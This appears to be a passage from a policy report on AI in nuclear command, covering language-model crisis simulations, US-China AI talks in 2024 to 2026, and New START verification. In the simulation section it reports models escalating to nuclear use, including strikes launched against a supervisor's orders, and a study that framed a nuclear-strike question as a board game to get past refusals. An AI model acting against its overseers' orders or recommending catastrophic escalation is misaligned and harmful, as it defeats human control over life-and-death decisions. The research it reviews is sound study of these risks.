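Sethi also argues that deterrence may survive all this, because an attacker can never be sure of destroying every weapon and even a small chance of retaliation should be enough to restrain it. The earlier table supports her argument, since an attacker with a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers still faces a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives. But those odds will only deter an attacker who calculates them correctly. The defender cannot count on that, and Sethi warns that a state confident in its AI could badly miscalculate.

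She recommends an air gap (a complete physical separation) between the launch command and the warning and decision-support systems. This would stop faulty software from sending an order, though an officer could still act on its faulty conclusion. She also suggests that states might forbid AI to draw up options for leaders, which goes further than any of the American commitments. She concedes that nobody could verify such steps, but thinks that states could usefully take them unilaterally if they were reasonably open about it.

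Khan's proposals are narrower and might be easier to adopt. India and Pakistan would reaffirm human control of nuclear launches and set up a communication channel for drone incidents. Automated air defences would need a second confirmation before engaging more targets during an ambiguous alert. The two countries made similar agreements in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and in 2005, to announce ballistic missile tests. Both have outlasted several crises.

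Limits on the forces themselves would be harder to agree on, because India is also concerned about China. South Asian Voices (2026) says India's growing readiness is mainly a response to Chinese advances but inevitably alarms Pakistan. India is therefore unlikely to accept limits on surveillance or missile readiness that bind only itself and Pakistan. It could more easily promise that people will check every warning, since keeping that promise would not weaken it against China.

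### North Korea and Israel

North Korea has about 60 warheads, and a 2022 law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. There is no public evidence of how it would carry this out or whether AI plays any part. Israel does not acknowledge its estimated 90 warheads, so it has no published nuclear doctrine to which it could add a rule on AI.

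## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The count is generous because it includes India and Pakistan, neither of which has put such a rule into its nuclear doctrine. Far fewer states have promised anything about the advice software may give before that decision. Whether they should make such promises depends partly on what language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, would advise in a crisis.

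In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated early, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game about the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes similar results from 2025 with 12 later models, including simulated nuclear strikes that models launched against a supervisor's orders.

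### Twenty-one games between machines

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which describes a longer and more elaborate game. The players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

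The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting line, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional measures, and ten nuclear steps. The nuclear steps ranged from stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

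The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also added accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen nuclear step with one that was one to three rungs higher. Each nuclear step had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of this happening, and only the side that had the accident was told.

At least one side made a nuclear signal in every game. In 95 per cent of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets, and in 76 per cent the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser nuclear action to the top of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter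 of nuclear steps.

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. In one game over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, made a limited nuclear strike and won. Its output for that turn included the reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The average escalation levels of Claude and Gemini hardly differed between the two settings.

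The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so they don't establish that time pressure itself makes a cautious model dangerous. In one, the prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the prompt included the statement that "all options must be considered" because the model's government faced destruction. The mineral rights scenario is better evidence because its text did not mention nuclear weapons, but only a few games used it. A proper test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

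The rules also favoured escalation. A concession could only lose territory, so it is not very surprising that no model made one. A state that launched an all-out attack could win outright, because the game might end before the victim had a turn to retaliate. The rules treated the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. Real nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back. The 95 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often these models would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

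The forecasts are more relevant to decision support, since a command might want software to predict a rival's next move. Payne found that the models were generally accurate, because they took their rivals' reputations into account. But between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts badly underestimated the rival, and some of these errors decided games. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. It forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities, and Claude lost.

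Human analysts make this mistake too, but software may make it worse. If months of correct forecasts have encouraged automation bias, officers will trust the program most just when a rival abandons its old habits.

### The same question, five times

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI published a benchmark, later revised, in which the models had nothing to win. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the others concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping another state from acquiring them.

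In one escalation scenario, a rival's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time, giving about 380,000 answers.

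Jensen and colleagues do not treat any answer as correct. For escalation, they report how often a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, weighting each scenario equally, and how often its five answers agreed.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
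| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |

All eight models chose nuclear options less often than the 40 per cent expected from random choice, but how much less varied considerably. Chinese companies made both the most and the least escalatory models, so the developer's country does not explain much of the variation.

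The disagreement between identical runs is more troubling for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of getting another answer and may conclude that the model is cautious. If five officers ask separately, the chance that at least one of them gets the nuclear recommendation is

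1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Engineers can make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls randomness in word choice, but repeatable answers may still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

Answers also varied with the country named in the prompt. Averaged over all the models, 31 per cent of answers chose a nuclear option when North Korea was the state seeking advice, and just under 10 per cent did when it was the United States. The gap may reflect differences in doctrine rather than bias, since some states threaten early nuclear use. In a small follow-up check, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its no-first-use policy. If that pattern holds more widely, a rival's software may use the rules a state publishes about its nuclear forces to predict that state's behaviour.

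The follow-up check also showed that multiple choice can hide the answer a model would prefer. In the main test, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control agreements in about 70 per cent of their answers. When the researchers added "None of the above", the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. They chose it less often on escalation, in 12 of 64 answers.

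The benchmark most needs a human comparison. Nobody has put these scenarios to a panel of generals and diplomats, so there is no way to tell whether making a nuclear threat in 15 per cent of answers is reckless or normal.

### How much the wording decides

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to a single move. A model advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game. The rival has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, and launching always wins the game. Touchent presented the scenario as a game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

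When the state was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write out all the analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

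GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves.

| Test | What the model faced | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent, in English | One move, certain victory, no retaliation | Every run |
| Payne, with a deadline | A contest for territory that would soon end | Every game |
| Payne, open-ended | A contest for territory with up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
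| Jensen and colleagues | A request for advice, with no score | Fewer than one answer in 10,000 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and the researchers used different settings. Even so, GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on what the researchers asked it to do, which makes it hard to tell from this table whether the model is hawkish or dovish.

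Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as an advantage. They reran part of the 2024 war game with a small model from the French company Mistral. A short instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear use. Lowering the model's temperature setting almost to zero cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation at no cost and without technical training.

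They have a point, since a military command can choose its own prompts and test them in advance. But the evidence is thin, consisting of ten runs of each version with one small model. And if fifty words can make a model less likely to escalate, a few careless ones may have the opposite effect. A staff officer in a crisis might well type that time is short and the country's survival is at stake. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

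### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also automate nuclear launch to convince its enemies that it will carry out its threats, since fear would not stop a machine from launching. The studies of advice do not cover this reason. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such a threat works on the people who receive it.

The surveys covered 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the second, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries. In the third, automated version, he added that an AI system would launch the weapon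 if Russia's early-warning system detected the attack. The public respondents read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read all three versions.

The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In simple terms, Britain should defy the threat only if

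*V* > *p* × *L*,

where *V* is the value of helping Estonia in this way, *p* is the chance that defiance leads to a nuclear attack and *L* is the loss from that attack. Carrying out the threat would be disastrous for Russia too, so people may doubt that Putin would do it. Automation is supposed to raise *p* by taking the last decision away from him.

Automation made the nuclear threat more credible to the public. In the first survey, people put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz had told these respondents that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They dropped that phrase from the second survey and still found that automation made the threat more credible, but its effect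 on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs put the chance of an attack at about 39 per cent for both automated and non-automated nuclear threats, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made MPs less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or given them a better excuse for backing down. With only 117 respondents, the result could also be partly due to chance. It is still a reason for concern, because a government that wants to coerce its rivals cares more about whether they back down than about how likely they think an attack is.

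The threat also has drawbacks. In the first survey, people thought an accidental launch was about 13 percentage points more likely with automation, though the MPs saw no significant difference. Nuclear threats of either kind also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament.

The experiment made it much easier for Russia to be believed than it would be in reality, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this, and also that its leader had kept no secret way to switch it off.

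### Writing rules for advice

These experiments can't be used to estimate the probability that AI advice would lead to nuclear war. None of them used real warning data, classified intelligence or software adapted by a military, and none included an officer who could question the model and overrule it. Newer models have replaced those that Payne tested, and the benchmark's results apply only to the versions it used. There is also no public evidence that any state has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes doing so.

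The simulations do give doctrine writers reason to regulate advice as well as launch authority. A promise that only a human may order a strike does not stop a model from recommending a nuclear threat one day and restraint the next in answer to the same question. Doctrine could bar models from forecasting an enemy's actions or recommending options for nuclear use until they pass tests for this inconsistency. Testers would repeat each question many times, reword it, add and remove deadlines, and change the names of the countries. They would retest after every update and every change to the model's standing instructions, since a new sentence there can matter as much as new software. The state could publish the requirement and keep the test questions secret.

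Sethi's proposal to forbid AI from drawing up options for leaders goes further than this evidence supports. If experienced officers are as inconsistent as the models, a ban would remove a tool without improving the advice. The case for a ban is strongest in the last minutes of a crisis, when there is no time to query the model again or consult anyone else, and weaker in peacetime planning, where several people review each option. An experiment in which officers handle the same crisis with and without a model would help settle whether a ban would improve the advice.

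The survey results support another rule, that a state should neither automate the decision to launch nor threaten to automate it. A government could still automate it in secret, but it would gain no bargaining power, because an automated system cannot pressure a rival that does not know about it.

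## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since then, their governments have set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The public texts of these talks do not extend the 2024 agreement to software that warns or advises a leader.

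### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

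The two governments apparently wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the American team treated them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used talks on climate.

Each side published its own summary of the talks. The White House called them candid and constructive but raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, while Beijing complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither summary contained a specific promise or mentioned nuclear weapons, even though a State Department official had urged China and Russia earlier that month to match the American, British and French promise to keep such weapons under human control.

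The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

### The Lima statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American readout, which records agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary included the same point. The leaders also agreed that military AI called for prudence.

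China had never before joined the United States in such a statement. The two countries were barely discussing nuclear weapons at the time because China had suspended their arms control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

But the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the American promise of 2022, it does not cover the warning that informs a leader, so China would not violate it if the Central Military Commission ordered retaliation because of a program's false alarm. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis could also claim to have complied, by arguing that a human had made the decision in advance.

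The leaders did not define "human control", say how either country could check that the other was complying, or assign any office to continue the work. Biden left the presidency nine weeks later.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. It suggests that cooperative agreements may be easier to reach on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear questions, and argues that worry about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. The Lima agreement fits that description, though it may have been easy to reach only because neither government planned to let a machine launch its missiles. An agreement on warning software would be a much better test of the idea because it would affect systems that both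 governments are building.

### A dialogue in the hands of trade officials

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They also announced a relationship of "strategic stability", a familiar term in nuclear policy. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts of the summit and found that the governments meant different things by the term. The White House presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the relationship. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that the leaders agreed on anything about nuclear forces.

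By July the planned agenda centred on the risks of the most advanced AI models and the protection of intellectual property, according to Asia Times (2026). The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it, and *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Lonergan notes that they met at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase, where the Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

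Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations did not, and this probably helps explain why the new talks moved faster. But neither man runs a nuclear command system. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The United States has no single equivalent. A trade delegation can agree to report a runaway commercial model, but it would need to include military officers to discuss whether software may summarise radar data for a president.

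Chow also reports that former American officials argue the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officers could take it as a reason to say as little as possible.

### What the two governments announced in September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments also announced "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

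*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it artificial intelligence. Washington uses the new term for AI in general, so it probably does not limit the talks to highly advanced systems. A literal reading could matter, however, because it could exclude the software most likely to cause a false alarm in a warning centre, which may be quite modest. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

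Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. China's separate readout of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". She sees this as an echo of the Lima text, but it omits nuclear weapons and therefore the only specific decision that the two countries had agreed to leave to humans. It is closer to the broad formula about human control in China's 2025 white paper on arms control than to the Lima text.

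Berkowitz points out that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel, because officers who already handle military emergencies would be involved from the start.

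Chinese commentary soon afterwards gave some idea of what the channel was for. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short and that specifics would have to wait until November. The account then set out three tasks:

- agree on what counts as a major risk and on which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
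- settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if a government fails to report;
- place AI governance in a broader framework in which more countries have a say.

The second task is more demanding than anything in the official texts, because a penalty for failing to report would make reporting through a voluntary channel mandatory. But the examples are about models that escape or run out of control, and the commentary does not mention nuclear command.

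The two countries may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan observes that China views AI risks partly as risks to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. If a model spread forged videos of Chinese leaders, Beijing might consider it a national security incident, while Washington might consider it an ordinary case of misuse.

### Bessent's claim after Shenzhen

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*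 (2026) reports. He also said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports both remarks.

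China's readout does not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not record any agreement by Trump or mention military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

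The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Official readouts leave things out, and the rule he described is close to positions that China has taken for years. Still, a rule that only one side has put on record is a weak basis for relying on the other side's restraint. (The three-way Shenzhen declaration is a separate text and belongs to the talks among the nuclear powers.)

The successive statements also differ in what they ask of people.

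| Date | On record from | What people must do | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both governments | "maintain human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| September 2026 | China | Keep AI "under human control" | AI in general |
| 19 November 2026 | China | Ensure AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general |
| 20 November 2026 | The US Treasury Secretary | "always be involved" | "any military decisions that SI makes" |

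Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war. A nuclear strike is a "major military action", so his second sentence would rule out automatic launch. It might not cover a cyberattack on a warning satellite, because the officers planning the attack might not consider it major.

Bessent's wording is also weaker, because "involved", like "involvement" in the three-state paper of 2022, means less than control. He also seems to accept, in the phrase "military decisions that SI makes", that the machine decides and a person takes some part. He was speaking on television, so one should not read too much into his grammar, but there is no agreed text to check it against.

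There is no public report that the dialogue's November session took place. On 24 November, a caption accompanying Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the session as due that month. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi will have another chance to publish firmer details when they meet, as scheduled, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

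### Lonergan's argument and two Cold War precedents

Erica Lonergan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, argues that the September measures should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between them, and have no means of enforcement or verification. By her standard, the channel succeeds if it prevents an accident from turning into a war, even if both countries keep building military AI as fast as they can.

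This description is right for the dialogue and the channel but fits the Lima statement less well. Arms control can limit how weapons are used as well as how many there are. The statement's promise that no machine will decide on nuclear use is a limit of the first kind, though it is vague and nobody can check it. The rule Bessent described would be another, but Lonergan was writing on 6 November, two weeks before Bessent announced it.

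She looks to the Cold War for guidance, and two agreements from that period show fairly clearly what the new channel lacks.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link for emergencies. It carried written text, which gave translators time to get the words right, though it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. The agreement did not limit any weapons or oblige either leader to use the link.

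The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved its value during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and aircraft from an American carrier set off towards the scene. The Soviet fleet was nearby and could have taken them for an attack force joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. A government could use the AI channel in the same way to explain something its software had done.

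The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required them to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. The navies agreed to give notice of dangerous exercises, exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Serious incidents became less common, although both fleets grew more capable.

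| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion for use | An emergency, as the leaders see it | Listed manoeuvres, hazards and collisions | Undefined |
| Who communicates | Heads of government | Captains at sea, then naval attachés | Not public |
| Review of past conduct | None | Yearly meeting of the two navies | None announced |
| Limits on forces | None | None | None |

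Both precedents support Lonergan's view that a measure can reduce danger without limiting forces, but they count against the idea that such measures work best when informal. The 1972 agreement was a formal commitment between governments, with rules specific enough for a captain to know when he had broken one. The September texts are closer to the hotline, which could be vague because it connected two leaders who would recognise an emergency. An engineer who finds that a model has entered a foreign network needs a rule about whether to report it, to whom and within how many minutes.

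A less famous agreement, from September 1971, might be a better model. Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The promise also covered signs of interference with those systems. With a few added words, this last provision could cover AI by requiring each country to report any of its own software that had entered, or might have entered, the other's warning or communications networks.

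The sea precedent is weaker for software because most of the evidence sits on computers that only the owner can inspect. At sea, either crew could see the other's gun swing towards it, and each navy could bring photographs to the yearly review. With software, one government may not know that an incident has occurred, and the other may not know whose program caused it.

### Whether anyone would believe the message

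Suppose an American program that defends military networks follows an intruder into a computer that happens to relay data from Chinese warning radars, and begins to disable the computer. Officers in Beijing would see part of their warning system fail and have to consider whether an attack was about to begin.

If an American cyber program began damaging Chinese systems, Washington could tell Beijing that the program had acted without orders. But a government preparing a real attack would send the same message, since sending it is easy and might delay the response. To be believed, the Americans would have to include something an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the addresses the program is using and a command that shuts it down. China could then stop the damage itself and would know within minutes whether the information was true. The message would also reveal how the program works,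 however, so the officers responsible for it would argue against sending it. Both governments would have to settle that argument before an incident, because there would be no time during one.

Experience with the existing military hotline has been discouraging. In AsiaOne's September report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 about a Chinese balloon over the United States. She blames such silences on a rigid hierarchy, where nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer".

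A delay of days would make the channel useless for negotiating during a cyberattack, but it could still carry a one-way warning. A written message can reach Beijing even if nobody replies, though it would help only if the office receiving it is allowed to pass it directly to the people monitoring the warning systems. This is a good reason to use text, as the hotline does, and to test the link regularly, so that staff have handled messages on it before an unexpected one arrives.

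### The Brookings proposals

In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, two participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security suggested how to fill some of these gaps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American perspective by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened the dialogue since 2019. AsiaOne reports that the dialogue helps inform official discussions, though neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

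Sisson argues that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because he fears that automated exchanges between two countries' cyber defences could escalate before anyone can intervene. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

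That last category is a sensible addition because a government may not know in the first hour what its software has done. If the channel accepted only firm explanations, the government might stay silent or issue a denial that later proves false.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Every statement since Lima has left room for this. A useful definition would settle, for example, whether an officer who presses an "accept" button under a machine-written summary is in control.

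On nuclear command, the American and Chinese proposals overlap almost completely, and they go well beyond Lima by covering attacks on a rival's command system. But both leave a large exception for attacks that a human starts. A general could order a cyberattack on the other country's nuclear communications and let AI choose the route and method without breaking either rule. The victim would be just as blind, and just as likely to fear that missiles would follow, as if a program had started the attack. A ban on all such attacks would remove that danger, but both militaries may want to keep that option in a war, and neither could easily verify that the other had given it up.

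The proposals, as AsiaOne describes them, also contain no specific rule for software that interprets warning data or drafts options for a leader. Negotiators could apply Jiang's definition of human control to such software. They could start by asking whether each country already requires an officer to check the software's output against the original sensor data.

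## Talks among the nuclear powers after New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It covered missiles, bombers and warheads and had no rules on software, but it gave officers and engineers from the two countries a reason to exchange data and meet regularly. Nothing has replaced it, so talks about AI in nuclear forces need another forum. By December 2026 there were three candidates: the P5 process, the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a dialogue that the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen on 19 November.

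### What New START counted, and how

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010. It set three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, with each heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

Twice a year each country gave the other a list of these weapons and their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Between lists, each side sent notices of changes, for instance when a missile left the factory or moved to another base. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices.

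Each country could also make 18 inspections a year. Ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons, where the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, the hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

Opening a few missiles was enough to make cheating risky because the hosts did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If each of the ten inspections opened one missile at random, the chance of finding at least one violation in a year would be

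1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and over two years it would be 88 per cent. This works for warheads because they are hard to remove in the hours before a visit. Software is much harder to check this way, since its owner can show inspectors one program and run another.

New START came closest to addressing the dangers of AI by barring each country from interfering with the other's means of monitoring compliance, such as satellites. An autonomous cyberattack on one of those satellites would have broken that rule.

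Most verification under New START had stopped long before the treaty expired. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the two countries made no formal agreement. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending the limits.

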